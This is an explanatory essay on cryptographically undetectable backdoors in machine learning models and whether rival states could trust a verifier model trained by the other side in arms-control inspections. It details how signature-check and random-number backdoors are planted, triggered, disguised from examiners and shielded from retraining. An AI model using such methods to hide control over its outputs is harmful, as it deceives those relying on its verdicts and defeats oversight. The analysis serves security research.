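# Undetectable backdoors in machine learning models and whether rival states could trust a verifier model

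## The problem of an inspector model trained by the other side

Machine learning offers a new way to check whether the parties to an arms control treaty are keeping it. A neural network takes in measurements, satellite pictures or documents and labels them as showing a violation or not. Chinese researchers have already designed such a network for nuclear warheads, and an American president has promised one for biological weapons. But whoever trains the network could build in a backdoor, a hidden way of controlling its verdicts. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model no feasible examination will find a backdoor, even if the examiner can read every number inside the model. These proofs raise the question of whether a state could trust the verdicts of a network its rival trained.

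### A Chinese network for telling warheads from decoys

A state that has promised to dismantle warheads could hand over decoys and keep the real ones. The usual safeguard is for inspectors to compare each warhead with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. In April 2025, four researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, part of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation, proposed a method that needs no template. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object that the inspector cannot know whether the template is a real weapon, that comparing warheads with it may reveal its design, and that it only works for weapons of that design. They would use a neural network to recognise a sufficient mass of enriched uranium in any shape.

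In the measurement, a source sends low-energy neutrons into the object, where they split uranium-235 but very little uranium-238. The splitting atoms emit faster neutrons, which a 32-by-32 grid of bubble detectors counts on the far side. A bubble detector is a small vial in which a passing neutron leaves a visible bubble, so it has no electronics for anyone to tap.

Without a barrier between the warhead and the detectors, the neutron counts would reveal the warhead's shape, and the simulated readings do show a clearly round object. So a polyethylene plate ten centimetres thick, with 400 holes in it, stands in front of the detectors. The host fills 60% of the holes with rods, in a pattern that the inspector does not know. The plate scatters the neutrons so that the map of counts no longer follows the weapon's outline. As long as the share of filled holes stays the same, the plate weakens the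 signal by about the same amount whatever the pattern, so an object with too little uranium-235 still gives fewer counts.

Lyu and colleagues simulated their training examples instead of measuring real warheads. They used MCNP5, a program that follows simulated neutrons along random paths (the Monte Carlo method). Each run produced one map of counts, which they labelled 1 if the object held enough fissile material and 0 if it did not. They based the real warhead on a simplified model that Steve Fetter and colleagues had published in 1990. To make fakes, they cut the uranium-235 content of the core from about 96% to 49%, or removed four kilograms from the core. They also tried loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as the warhead's core. The network is supposed to pass these as real, because it tests for material and should contain no information about design.

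It is hard to judge how well the network does this, because the paper gives no error rate or number of training examples. The paper shows pairs of count maps that look different to the eye and states that the network tells them apart.

Press coverage is rosier than the paper. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, a reprint from the South China Morning Post, mentions "millions" of virtual components and "extremely high accuracy", but the paper gives no figures to support either claim. The article also says the study showed that several rounds of inspection bring the odds of deception close to zero. The paper calculates such odds only for a textbook story about zero-knowledge protocols, which are ways to convince someone of a fact without revealing anything else. In the story, a man claims to know the password to a door deep inside a ring-shaped tunnel. If he is lying,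 he has a one in two chance in each round of coming out on the side that the checker calls for, so his chance of never being caught in 16 rounds is 1 in 65,536. Lyu and colleagues hold that the same principle covers their warhead test, but they do not calculate the odds for it. The calculation requires the result of each round to be independent of the others, whereas a network with a hidden rule inside it would make the same error in every round.

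Lyu and colleagues worry about back doors in earlier schemes, which rely on an information barrier, an electronic device that measures a secret object and shows only a yes or a no. They object that each side has to trust that the other hid nothing in the electronics, and that a back door could leak the secrets the device is meant to protect. They never raise the same objection to their own network, which is odd, because a trained network is probably no easier to inspect than a circuit board.

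Under the proposal by Lyu and colleagues, the inspected state declares its material, and the two states then work together to run the simulations, train the network, seal the finished program, and prepare the rods and detectors. At the inspection, the host builds its secret wall of rods, while the inspector switches on the neutron source and feeds the counts to the network. The Star's report describes software that could be "jointly coded" and "must be sealed", which is slightly stronger than the original, where joint training and sealing are steps in a flow chart. Lyu and colleagues leave open the important questions of who chooses the network's random starting weights and who vouches for the simulated examples. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, rate verification as one of the better subjects for rivals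 to research together, but they also list backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure among the ways cooperation can do harm.

### The American pledge on biological weapons

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead the enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention by building "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". The convention, which dates from 1972, has no verification system. Fluegel (2025) recounts in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the speech surprised specialists because the United States had refused to support a verification proposal in 2001 after years of negotiation.

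Very little followed. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the arms control blog The Trench, describes a search that found no fact sheet or working paper, only a lunchtime side event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, described uses of AI such as helping states fill in their voluntary reports and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He did not reach verification until the last paragraph of his remarks, and he did not connect it to AI. According to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped a question from someone at a non-governmental organisation about how to make sure that such a system works and keeps people's confidence.

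The treaty talks in August 2026 had moved on to other things, and a year after the speech their public record contained no design for the promised system and did not say who would train it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes delegates settling which topics a future group on verification might discuss, with the US delegation raising questions about the words "legally-binding". By the opening day they had one working paper, from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) counted five negotiating days left before the working group has to report to a review conference in 2027. The White House's biosecurity staff had shrunk from about 30 people under the previous president to a handful, according to a Washington Post story cited in UNN's *The Trump administration fears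 that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026).

That last point may decide whether other states could accept it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* expects states to reject "black box" judgments of their compliance and some to resist any system controlled by one country or company. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* makes transparency and auditability conditions of effective enforcement. These recommendations assume that an audit can settle whether a model is trustworthy, and the proofs about backdoors cast doubt on that assumption.

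### The terms, and a running example

Suppose two rival states sign a treaty that limits some class of object, and agree to use a neural network to classify the items that inspectors examine in both countries. The network takes a list of sensor readings for each item and labels the item "compliant" or "violation". Even if its makers are honest, the network misses 5% of violations and raises a false alarm on 2% of compliant items. In a round of 1,000 items with 20 violations among them, it will catch about 19 of the violations and also flag about 20 of the 980 compliant items, so roughly half of its alarms will be false.

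This network is a *verifier model*, a trained model that judges whether a state is keeping an agreement. The *training state* trains it, and the *relying state* is the rival that has to decide whether to accept its verdicts. If the United States built the biological weapons system and Russia had to rely on it, the United States would be the training state and Russia the relying state. The *examiner* searches the model for backdoors on the relying state's behalf, and could be, for instance, a Russian university laboratory given six months.

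A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that someone who knows a secret can use to change the model's output on chosen inputs. In the running example, a crude backdoor might return "compliant" whenever twelve particular readings end in twelve particular digits, whatever else the readings show. A *trigger* is an input that activates the backdoor, or a change to an input that makes it do so. Here, that would be a set of readings with the right final digits, or the small adjustment that produces them. The *backdoor key* is the secret needed to make triggers, which here is the twelve digits and which readings they belong to.

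How hard the rule is to find depends on the examiner's access to the model. An examiner with *black-box access* can only feed the model inputs and see its outputs. One with *white-box access* has the model's full description (its architecture and all its weights), as does anyone who downloads a model that a company has released openly. A programmer with white-box access would soon find the crude rule above, since they could read the digits off, but the backdoors in the proofs are much better hidden.

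Those proofs mostly concern examiners who use an *efficient algorithm*, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Adding up a list of readings is efficient, because a list twice as long takes twice as much work. Trying every way of filling the holes in the Chinese plate is inefficient, because there are more than 10^115 patterns with 240 of the 400 holes filled, and each further hole nearly doubles the number. A proof about efficient algorithms doesn't rule out finding the backdoor through a search that long, but such a search is of little use to a relying state.

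### What a backdoor could do to a treaty

The state that trains the inspector model could use a backdoor to steal secrets from inspected sites, raise false alarms against its rival, or clear its own violations. These attacks differ in whether they need a trigger and in who controls the input.

The training state can use the model to steal secrets without a trigger. The relying state, which is the host here, supplies the input, but the training state only has to read the output. If the model prints a confidence score to six decimal places, the last few digits can carry a coded measurement of the object without looking suspicious. A label alone carries much less. A model that outputs only a label and has to keep its false alarms at 2% can leak at most about 0.14 bits per compliant item, or about 140 bits in a round of 1,000, which might be enough for a few dimensions or masses. The host's best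 protection is to limit what reaches the model. The Chinese plate does this by limiting what the detectors record.

False alarms are harder for the training state to arrange. It could make the model more likely to flag every item, but a test on a few thousand compliant items would expose that, and the state's own sites would get more false alarms too. To target only the rival, it needs a trigger, but the rival prepares the items. The trigger would therefore have to be a feature the rival's items already have, such as a type of container that only the rival uses, or be added by tampering with the data between the sensor and the model.

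A system for biological weapons would be easier to exploit. The one sketched in Georgetown Security Studies Review would draw on publications, patents and procurement notices, and the Review warns that people could feed it false sources. Anyone can publish a document containing the phrase that triggers the backdoor. Among 1,000 compliant items, one expects 20 false alarms, give or take four or five, so five extra at sites the training state wants to get into would be hard to tell from ordinary errors.

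To clear its own violations, the training state needs a trigger, because a model that overlooked violations in general would fail any test with known violations. The state holds the backdoor key and controls the input, since the inspected items are its own, on its own territory, and it can prepare them as it likes. Sensor noise limits this somewhat, so the last digits of the readings would be a poor place for the trigger in practice. A rule that the relying state brings the sensors also limits it somewhat.

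The Chinese scheme gives the host more opportunity to trigger a backdoor than most schemes do, because the host picks the pattern of rods and the inspector must not see it. If some special pattern made the network return "real" for a decoy, the secrecy that protects the warhead would also hide the trigger. Lyu and colleagues do not consider this possibility. It is unclear whether a network could recognise a pattern through ten centimetres of polyethylene, though their simulated count maps for two patterns do differ.

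The verdicts would not expose the training state either. If it puts triggers on all 20 of its violations, the round of 1,000 items will produce about 20 alarms, all false. A model without a backdoor would produce about the same number for a state with no violations. So the relying state will want to test the model before accepting it. Suppose it runs 100,000 items of its own choosing through the sealed box without knowing the key. Even with the crude twelve-digit rule, its chance of hitting a trigger is about one in ten million, and the error rates it measures will be 5% and 2%.

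## Backdoors that no test of inputs and outputs can reveal

A determined search would expose the twelve-digit rule, even though a test on 100,000 items would miss it. About one random input in 10^12 satisfies the rule, so a computer that ran the model on 10^12 random inputs a second would hit a trigger about once a second. A training state that fears such a search needs a rule with far more combinations, and some assurance that the examiner has no faster way to find a trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to achieve both with digital signatures, the method phones use to check that a software update comes from the manufacturer. They also gave the first precise definition of an undetectable backdoor. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for loan applications, and the company secretly sells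 applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

### The definition

The definition uses three efficient algorithms. *Train* is the honest procedure. It takes labelled examples and returns a model h, which gives each input x a verdict of +1 ("compliant", in the running example) or −1 ("violation"). *Backdoor* takes the same examples and returns a model h* together with a backdoor key bk. *Activate* takes an input and the key, and returns a trigger that lies within a fixed small distance of the input and gets the opposite verdict:

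h*(Activate(x; bk)) = −h*(x)

A number n, the security parameter, sets how hard the secret is to guess, much as the length of a key does in encryption.

To see what "undetectable" means, imagine a game. A referee tosses a coin, runs either Train or Backdoor depending on how it lands, and hands the resulting model to an examiner, who has to say which procedure made it. Someone who guesses will be right half the time. The two procedures are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing. As a formula, let A be the examiner's algorithm, and let it output 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. Then for every efficient A,

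|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h*) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

The left side is the gap between how often A flags honest models and how often it flags backdoored ones. If A flags 60% of backdoored models and 10% of honest ones, the gap is 0.5. The right side is a quantity that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as n grows. For example, 2^(−n) shrinks that fast, but 1/n^10 does not.

The strength of this guarantee depends on what A is allowed to see. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if the inequality holds even when A has white-box access, and black-box undetectable if it holds when A has black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version in which A sees only statistics such as error rates, roughly like a state that has to rely on someone else's test report.

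Even black-box undetectability requires the backdoored model h* to be about as accurate as the honest model h. If h* missed 8% of violations and h missed 5%, the examiner could tell them apart by counting errors. Under the definition, the examiner also knows Train, the honest training procedure. Unlike the examiner, a relying state that has never seen this procedure has nothing to compare the model with.

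### A first attempt with parities

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a backdoor that needs no cryptography. They divide the numbers in the input into n groups and record whether each group contains an odd or an even number of non-negative values, which gives n bits. The backdoor key is a random string of n bits. If the input's bits match the key, the sign of one designated number determines the model's output, and the network is bypassed.

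An input matches a randomly chosen key with probability 2^(−n). But someone with the key can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number in each of the n groups, and can then choose the verdict by flipping the sign of the designated number if needed. With n = 128, this takes at most 129 sign flips, which leave the magnitude of every number unchanged.

This backdoor already defeats random testing, but an examiner with white-box access can read the key in the model. Anyone who knows the grouping can also learn the key from a single trigger, because the trigger's parities are the key. The first time a rival caught the training state cheating with this backdoor, the rival would gain the ability to use it too.

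### Digital signatures

A digital signature scheme has three algorithms. The first makes a pair of keys, a *signing key* that the owner keeps secret and a *checking key* that anyone may have. The second uses the signing key to compute a signature, a string of bits that depends on the message. The third uses the checking key to accept or reject a signature on a given message. A phone holds only the manufacturer's checking key, so it can recognise a genuine update, but a thief who takes the phone apart can't sign a false one.

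The scheme is unforgeable if an efficient forger who can ask the owner to sign many messages of the forger's choice still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid pair of message and signature that the owner did not supply. The construction uses the strong version, in which a new signature on an old message also counts as a forgery.

Signatures depend on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The usual example is multiplying two large prime numbers, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Cryptographers proved around 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build an unforgeable signature scheme.

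### Hiding a signature check in a model

The construction reads every input as a message with a signature attached. It splits the bits of the input into a long part w, a single bit y and a block σ (sigma) of n bits. The backdoored model is then

h*(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The model contains the checking key, and the signing key is the backdoor key. To make the model clear a violation, the training state leaves w unchanged, sets y to 0, signs (w, y) and replaces σ with the signature. Setting y to 1 would produce a false alarm instead. At most n + 1 bits change, and in the running example these could be the last binary digits of a few hundred sensor readings. Each item needs its own signature, so the triggers need not share any visible pattern.

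The proof that queries can't reveal this is short. The two models agree on every input that has no valid signature in it. So an examiner who can tell them apart must, at some point, submit an input that has one. Now suppose a forger wants to attack somebody else's signature scheme. The forger takes the public checking key, builds h* around it (which doesn't require the signing key), runs the examiner's algorithm on h* and checks each query for a valid signature. If the examiner succeeds, the forger has a signature that the owner never made. Written out,

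|Pr[A^h = 1] − Pr[A^h* = 1]| ≤ Pr[A submits a valid signature] ≤ n^(−ω(1))

where A^h means that A can query h but not look inside it.

The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggers does not help anyone make new ones. It covers every procedure because the construction uses nothing about the original model, h. The construction works for a neural network, a decision tree or a page of rules, and the training state can add the backdoor to a finished model without the training data. The proof shows slightly more than the theorem claims. As *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) summarises it, the examiner cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Goldwasser and colleagues add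 that this stays true even if the examiner has the model's full description.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but it would be strange for a relying state to count on their not existing, because its own encrypted messages would then be at risk too. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) calls their existence the minimal cryptographic assumption, and Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* says the guarantee of undetectability holds as long as any kind of cryptography is possible.

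### The numbers, and an implementation

If a valid 128-bit signature triggers the backdoor, and one signature in 2^128 is valid for each message, each guess has a 2^(−128) chance of succeeding. An examiner who tries 10^12 inputs a second for a century (about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds) makes about 3.2 × 10^21 guesses, or 2^71. The chance that any of them triggers the backdoor is about 2^71 × 2^(−128) = 2^(−57), or less than one in 10^17. For the relying state's test on 100,000 items, the chance is about 2^(−111).

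Those figures are for blind guessing. The theorem also covers cleverer methods, but only in the limit of large n, so it gives no figure for any particular length. Such a figure has to come from the best known attacks on a specific scheme. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, has 512-bit signatures, and the best known attack with ordinary computers takes about 2^128 operations, or about 10^17 centuries at 10^12 operations a second.

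Even if an examiner happened to test an input that triggers the backdoor, the result would be easy to overlook. The examiner has no honest copy of the model for comparison, and an honest network also misses 5% of violations, so the miss could look like an ordinary error.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version of the backdoor for image classifiers. They hid a message and its signature in the lowest bits of an image's pixels, where the eye can't see them, and added a signature check beside ResNet-18, a standard network. The check leaves the network itself unchanged, so on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the clean model and the backdoored model both had 80.11% accuracy when the signature was in the wrong place. With a valid signature in the right place, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 1.03%. On CIFAR-10,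 a set of much smaller pictures, it fell from about 92% to 0.8%.

Ngo and colleagues also found that extracting the hidden bits takes time, a clue the theorem does not cover because it is only about inputs and outputs. With Dilithium2, a scheme meant to resist quantum computers, each signature is 2,420 bytes long, and decoding took up to 25.8 times as long as the classification. They timed the model with the backdoor active, but their algorithm decodes every image before it checks for a signature, so ordinary images should be slow as well. An examiner who timed the model might therefore notice the delay. This is a weak defence, though. Ngo and colleagues expect that running the decoding in parallel would cut the delay, the delay matters less for larger networks, and a sealed box could wait a fixed time before giving any verdict.

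Noise is a bigger obstacle for the training state. In the experiments, a single wrong pixel stopped the backdoor from working. A state can control every bit of a data file it submits, but not every bit of the measurements its rival's detector takes of a metal container. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that a reader can repair damaged ones, would make the signature less fragile. But the model also has to recover the exact message that the training state signed, and if that message includes noisy measurements, the signature will usually fail.

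### What a relying state can do with one caught trigger

The formal definition of non-replicability compares two attackers who each try to produce two inputs that are close together but get different verdicts. Both have the model, but only the first can ask the key holder to turn as many inputs as it likes into triggers, and it may not reuse those triggers in its answer. The backdoor is non-replicable if the first attacker's chance of success is at most negligibly higher than the second's. The definition has to be comparative because honest networks usually have such pairs too, known as *adversarial examples*, and an attacker can look for them without a key.

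In the proof for the signature backdoor, the second attacker simulates the first. It generates a pair of keys, replaces the model's checking key with its own, and answers the first attacker's requests for triggers. Anything new the first attacker finds cannot contain a valid signature, since that would be a forgery. It must be a weakness of the honest model h, which the second attacker has found without help.

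Suppose the relying state has kept the readings for item 412, which the model cleared, and an informant tells it that the item was a decoy. One miss doesn't prove there is a backdoor, but the relying state can submit the same readings again with one bit changed. The signature no longer matches, so the verdict comes from the honest network and switches to "violation" unless that network also misjudges the item. Changing any other bit instead has the same effect. Ordinary networks are rarely that sensitive, so this would be good evidence of a backdoor.

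Catching one trigger would not help the relying state predict the next, which will have a different signature. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes the general point that blocking triggers one at a time fails against an attacker who can keep making new ones. The relying state also can't use a caught trigger to clear its own violations. That makes a signature backdoor much safer for the training state than the parity version.

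White-box access helps the relying state considerably, because the checking key is inside the model. If the relying state finds the key, it can test every new input for a valid signature before running the model on it, and can search the records of past inspections for items that had one. The Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls this kind of defence dynamic. In static detection, the examiner has to judge the model without being given any particular input, and the black-box theorem concerns only this case. The training state would also find it hard to explain a valid signature in an old inspection record, since the relying state could not have forged it. The training state could only reply that its rival had tampered with the model, so both sides would need a record of exactly which model they had accepted.

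Non-replicability depends on what the signature covers, and the implementation by Ngo and colleagues seems to fall short of the theorem. It signs a short text and the image's true label, but not the rest of the image, so anyone who copied the hidden bits from one caught image into another would apparently set off the backdoor again without forging a signature. If a training state that wants to cheat a physical inspection signs the full set of readings, noise will invalidate the signature, but if it signs only a short message, its rival can copy the message and signature. Signing coarsely rounded readings might be a workable compromise, though noise would still push some of them over a rounding boundary.

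### Further training may leave the backdoor in place

A relying state that holds the weights might try to damage a backdoor it can't find by training the model a little more. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a training state can make this useless. For every network N, there is another network N′ that gives the same output on every input, is only a constant factor larger and one layer deeper, and does not change under gradient descent, whatever measure of error the relying state uses.

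N′ runs three copies of N in parallel and takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and N′ outputs 1 if the sum is at least 3/2. Changing one weight inside a copy can alter only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The final layer is just as stable because unaltered copies always agree, so their sum is 0 or 3 and any threshold between those values gives the same result. Since no small change to a single weight affects the output, every derivative is zero and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

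This protection is weaker than it sounds. The proof only covers changes to one weight at a time, so it doesn't apply if someone adds noise to all the weights at once, or deletes two of the copies and trains the third. It also relies on units that output exactly 0 or 1, which practitioners normally avoid because gradient descent can't train them. A network whose weights never change, whatever data it is trained on, is also obviously abnormal, so the relying state would have a good reason to reject the model even though it hadn't removed the backdoor.

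The signature check somewhat resists removal by gradient descent even without the three copies. It always outputs "off" on inputs without a valid signature, so with suitable units at the end, the training data produce no gradient on its weights. This assumes that the data contain no triggers, which may stop being true once the relying state has caught one. Gradient descent is also only one way to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose another, which is to average the verdict over noisy copies of the input.

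### What an examiner sees inside the model

Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has the model may be able to tell that it contains a backdoor. In the simplest version, coauthor Michael Kim told Quanta Magazine, the signature check is a separate piece of code attached to the network. A competent examiner would find that code quickly.

The training state can disguise the check to some extent. Some signature schemes based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have a check that fits into a network four layers deep, so it could run alongside an ordinary deep network without adding any layers. Goldwasser and colleagues think the result would look fairly natural, but they have no proof that an examiner could not spot it. Another option is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can follow it. An obfuscated model might still look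 suspicious, but as Quanta Magazine notes, it would give the trainer plausible deniability. Bogdanov and colleagues describe constructions of this type as far from practical. (Other backdoors do provably survive white-box access, by tampering with the random numbers used in training.)

Kaneko proves that false labels in the training data cannot teach a network a rule that is infeasible to learn. The training state therefore can't get the network to learn the check from examples and has to insert it some other way.

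A signature check is not necessarily a backdoor, however. Ngo and colleagues use nearly the same circuit for legitimate purposes, such as proving who owns a model, admitting only authorised users and tracing leaked copies. A training state caught with one could claim that it was a watermark. The relying state can't produce a trigger to prove otherwise, but it can reject the model without one, so it probably shouldn't spend long on that argument. A treaty could also ban signature checks from the verifier model.

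### Treaties that offer only queries

A training state may have honest reasons to refuse white-box access. The weights could reveal secrets from its training data, such as details of its warheads. They would also make it easier for the relying state to find adversarial examples and use them to get its own violations past the model. In the Chinese warhead scheme, the inspector feeds neutron counts to a sealed program. A refusal to open the model is therefore not evidence of cheating. But a dishonest trainer can also offer only a sealed model, so a relying state that had no part in the training cannot tell from the offer whether the trainer is honest.

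If the relying state accepts query access, its tests are still worth running to measure the model's error rates on items without a trigger. But a training state with a backdoor decides which of its items have a trigger. More queries don't help reveal the backdoor, even though a longer test would look like a concession in negotiations.

Using shorter inputs might help, because the theorem needs inputs longer than the signature, and short inputs allow an exhaustive search. Ten readings, each rounded to one of 16 levels, make 40 bits, or about 10^12 possible inputs, which the fast examiner could try in about a second. However, that may be too little information to recognise a warhead. In the Chinese scheme, the host can choose among more than 10^115 patterns of rods. That is about 380 bits, enough for a 128-bit signature but not for a 512-bit Ed25519 signature, although the scattering and the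 counting noise would remove much of this information.

A model that reads documents has no such protection. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, shorter than many web addresses, and a state that writes its own declarations can reproduce every character exactly. For a system like the one sketched for the Biological Weapons Convention, a relying state with only query access would therefore have little basis for trusting the model besides its opinion of the trainer.

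## Backdoors that stay hidden when the weights are open

An examiner who can read a model's weights might find a signature check among them. The state that trains the model can avoid this risk by planting a backdoor without adding anything to the network. Training uses many random numbers, mainly to set the weights before learning starts. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for certain simple networks, a trainer who controls these numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with white-box access and the training data.

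### Tampering only with the random numbers

The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the random numbers from the wrong distribution, one with a secret built into it. Anyone who knows the secret can control the finished network. To everyone else the numbers look properly drawn, because no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from numbers that are.

This technique works even if the relying state supplies all the training data and demands a mathematical proof that the trainer ran exactly the agreed program on it. The trainer could honestly provide that proof, and even publish the random numbers it used, and the network would still have a backdoor. Taking the choice of random numbers away from the trainer would prevent this, for instance by having both states derive them from a joint seed.

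### A network of random cosines

The main construction uses random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer. For an item x with d sensor readings, its verdict is

h(x) = sign( w₁·cos(2π(⟨g₁, x⟩ + b₁)) + … + w_m·cos(2π(⟨g_m, x⟩ + b_m)) )

Each g is a list of d weights, and ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of the readings, each multiplied by its weight. The trainer draws every weight in g from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and every b uniformly from between 0 and 1. Each cosine is a *feature*, a number between −1 and 1 that rises and falls with the readings. Training sets only the output weights w and leaves the g's and b's unchanged. With enough features, this method does about as well as one that needs more computation and judges each item by its similarity to the training examples.

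If one plots the honest g's as points in d dimensions, they form a round cloud. In the backdoored network, the cloud consists of thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. The layers are stacked along a secret direction, and the backdoor key, bk, is a list of d numbers that points in this direction. The spacing is such that for every g in the network,

⟨g, bk⟩ ≈ k + ½

where k is a whole number that differs from one g to the next. The product might be 7.5 or −3.5, but never 7.0 or 7.2.

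To activate the backdoor, the training state adds the key to the readings, so that x becomes x + bk. Each feature then becomes

cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2π⟨g, bk⟩) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

If ⟨g, bk⟩ is 7.5, for example, the extra term is 15π, or seven and a half turns. The seven full turns leave the cosine unchanged, and the half turn reverses its sign. This happens to every feature, so their weighted sum also changes sign, whatever output weights training produced, and the verdict flips. The products are only approximately half-integers, so the flip could fail for an item whose sum is almost zero, but the trainer can reduce this risk by making the layers thinner.

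The key reverses the network's verdict, whatever it is, so the training state has to use it carefully. Adding the key to all 20 violations in the running example would clear the 19 that the network catches but raise an alarm on the one it would have missed. The state can avoid this by checking each item beforehand on its own copy of the network.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the key needs to change only about d^ε of the d readings, for any fixed ε above zero. With 10,000 readings and ε = ½, it would change 100. The key also tolerates noise better than a signature does, because adding it to a noisy set of readings reverses whatever verdict those readings would have had.

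### Why an examiner cannot see the layers

The proof rests on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). A player receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d numbers from the standard normal distribution. Either each z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y, or

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

Here s is a secret direction, γ is a scale factor of at least 2√d, e is a little noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The player has to say which kind of pairs these are. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that this is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, the problem behind much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Someone who knows s can make pancakes from such pairs by keeping only the y's whose z is close to ½. The key is then γs. (To confine the key to a few readings, the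 trainer does this for those readings alone and draws the other weights honestly.)

Suppose an examiner could efficiently recognise the backdoored networks. Someone with a batch of lists, either honest or from pancakes, could use them as the hidden layer of a network, train the output weights as usual and give the network to the examiner. The examiner's answer would reveal where the lists came from, which would solve the lattice problem. A relying state that could find this backdoor could therefore also break a good deal of modern cryptography.

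Spectral detectors, a popular type of backdoor detector originally aimed at poisoning, look for directions in which a cloud of points has an unusual spread. The pancakes are so close together that the spread in the secret direction is almost exactly the same as in every other. In the example with 100 altered readings, the key has a length of about 20 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so the pancakes are 1/20 = 0.05 apart in a cloud whose standard deviation is 1, and dozens of them fit across it. A cleverer spectral method that picked up even a faint trace of them would be an efficient algorithm for telling pancakes from a round cloud, which the proof rules out unless the lattice problem is easy. Goldwasser and colleagues add that earlier work had already shown, without any assumption from cryptography, that large families of statistical methods fail on closely related problems.

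An examiner with unlimited computing power would detect the backdoor by trying every direction until all the products came out as half-integers, so the backdoor is computationally but not statistically undetectable.

### Weaknesses of the cosine backdoor

Anyone who has readings of the same item with and without the trigger can learn the key by subtracting one set from the other. The relying state could do this by measuring a suspicious item, removing whatever the host had added and measuring it again. The difference would be the key, apart from noise. Multiplying the key by each g in the network would give half-integers every time, which has no innocent explanation. The relying state could also use the key on its own items. But it could not tell which past items had carried a trigger, because adding or subtracting the key flips the verdict on any readings.

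A more basic problem, which Bogdanov and colleagues credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, is that people without the key can flip the verdict with a smaller change than its owner uses. A rough calculation suggests that a change of length 1 in a random direction shifts a typical feature by roughly a full turn, and by a different amount for each feature. This scrambles the features, so the verdict flips about half the time. Someone who tries a few random changes of length 1 will soon find one that works, whereas the key in the example has a length of 20. A network this brittle would be a poor verifier model even if its trainer were honest.

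The construction still matters as a proof of concept because it shows that open weights, open data and a correct training run do not together guarantee an honest network. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider a training method that provably yields networks with no adversarial examples. If that method had a white-box undetectable backdoor, a cheat could make networks in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish them from the robust ones. The relying state could then not accept a robustness certificate based on tests of the finished network. The cosine network does not illustrate this well, since even its honest version is not robust.

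### A version with ReLU units

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction for a network of ReLU units, which are among the most common building blocks in modern networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The network averages m units of the form ReLU(⟨g, x⟩) and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold. Training sets only this threshold.

The trainer again tampers with the g's, this time by drawing them from a normal distribution whose variance is 1 in almost every direction but 1 + θ along a secret direction ν, which involves only a few of the readings. The trigger adds λν, a multiple of ν, to the input. This makes the values going into the ReLU units vary more widely, and since the units output zero for negative values, their average output goes up.

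For instance, an ordinary input of length 1 gives an average of about 0.4. With θ = 1 and λ = 2, the trigger raises it to about 1.2, enough to pass a threshold of 1. The backdoor works only in this direction. In the running example, +1 means "compliant", so the training state could clear its violations but not raise false alarms. The honest network is again a toy that does little more than measure the length of its input, so the same change to the input would raise its average to about 0.9 without any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues say they made no attempt to optimise this construction.

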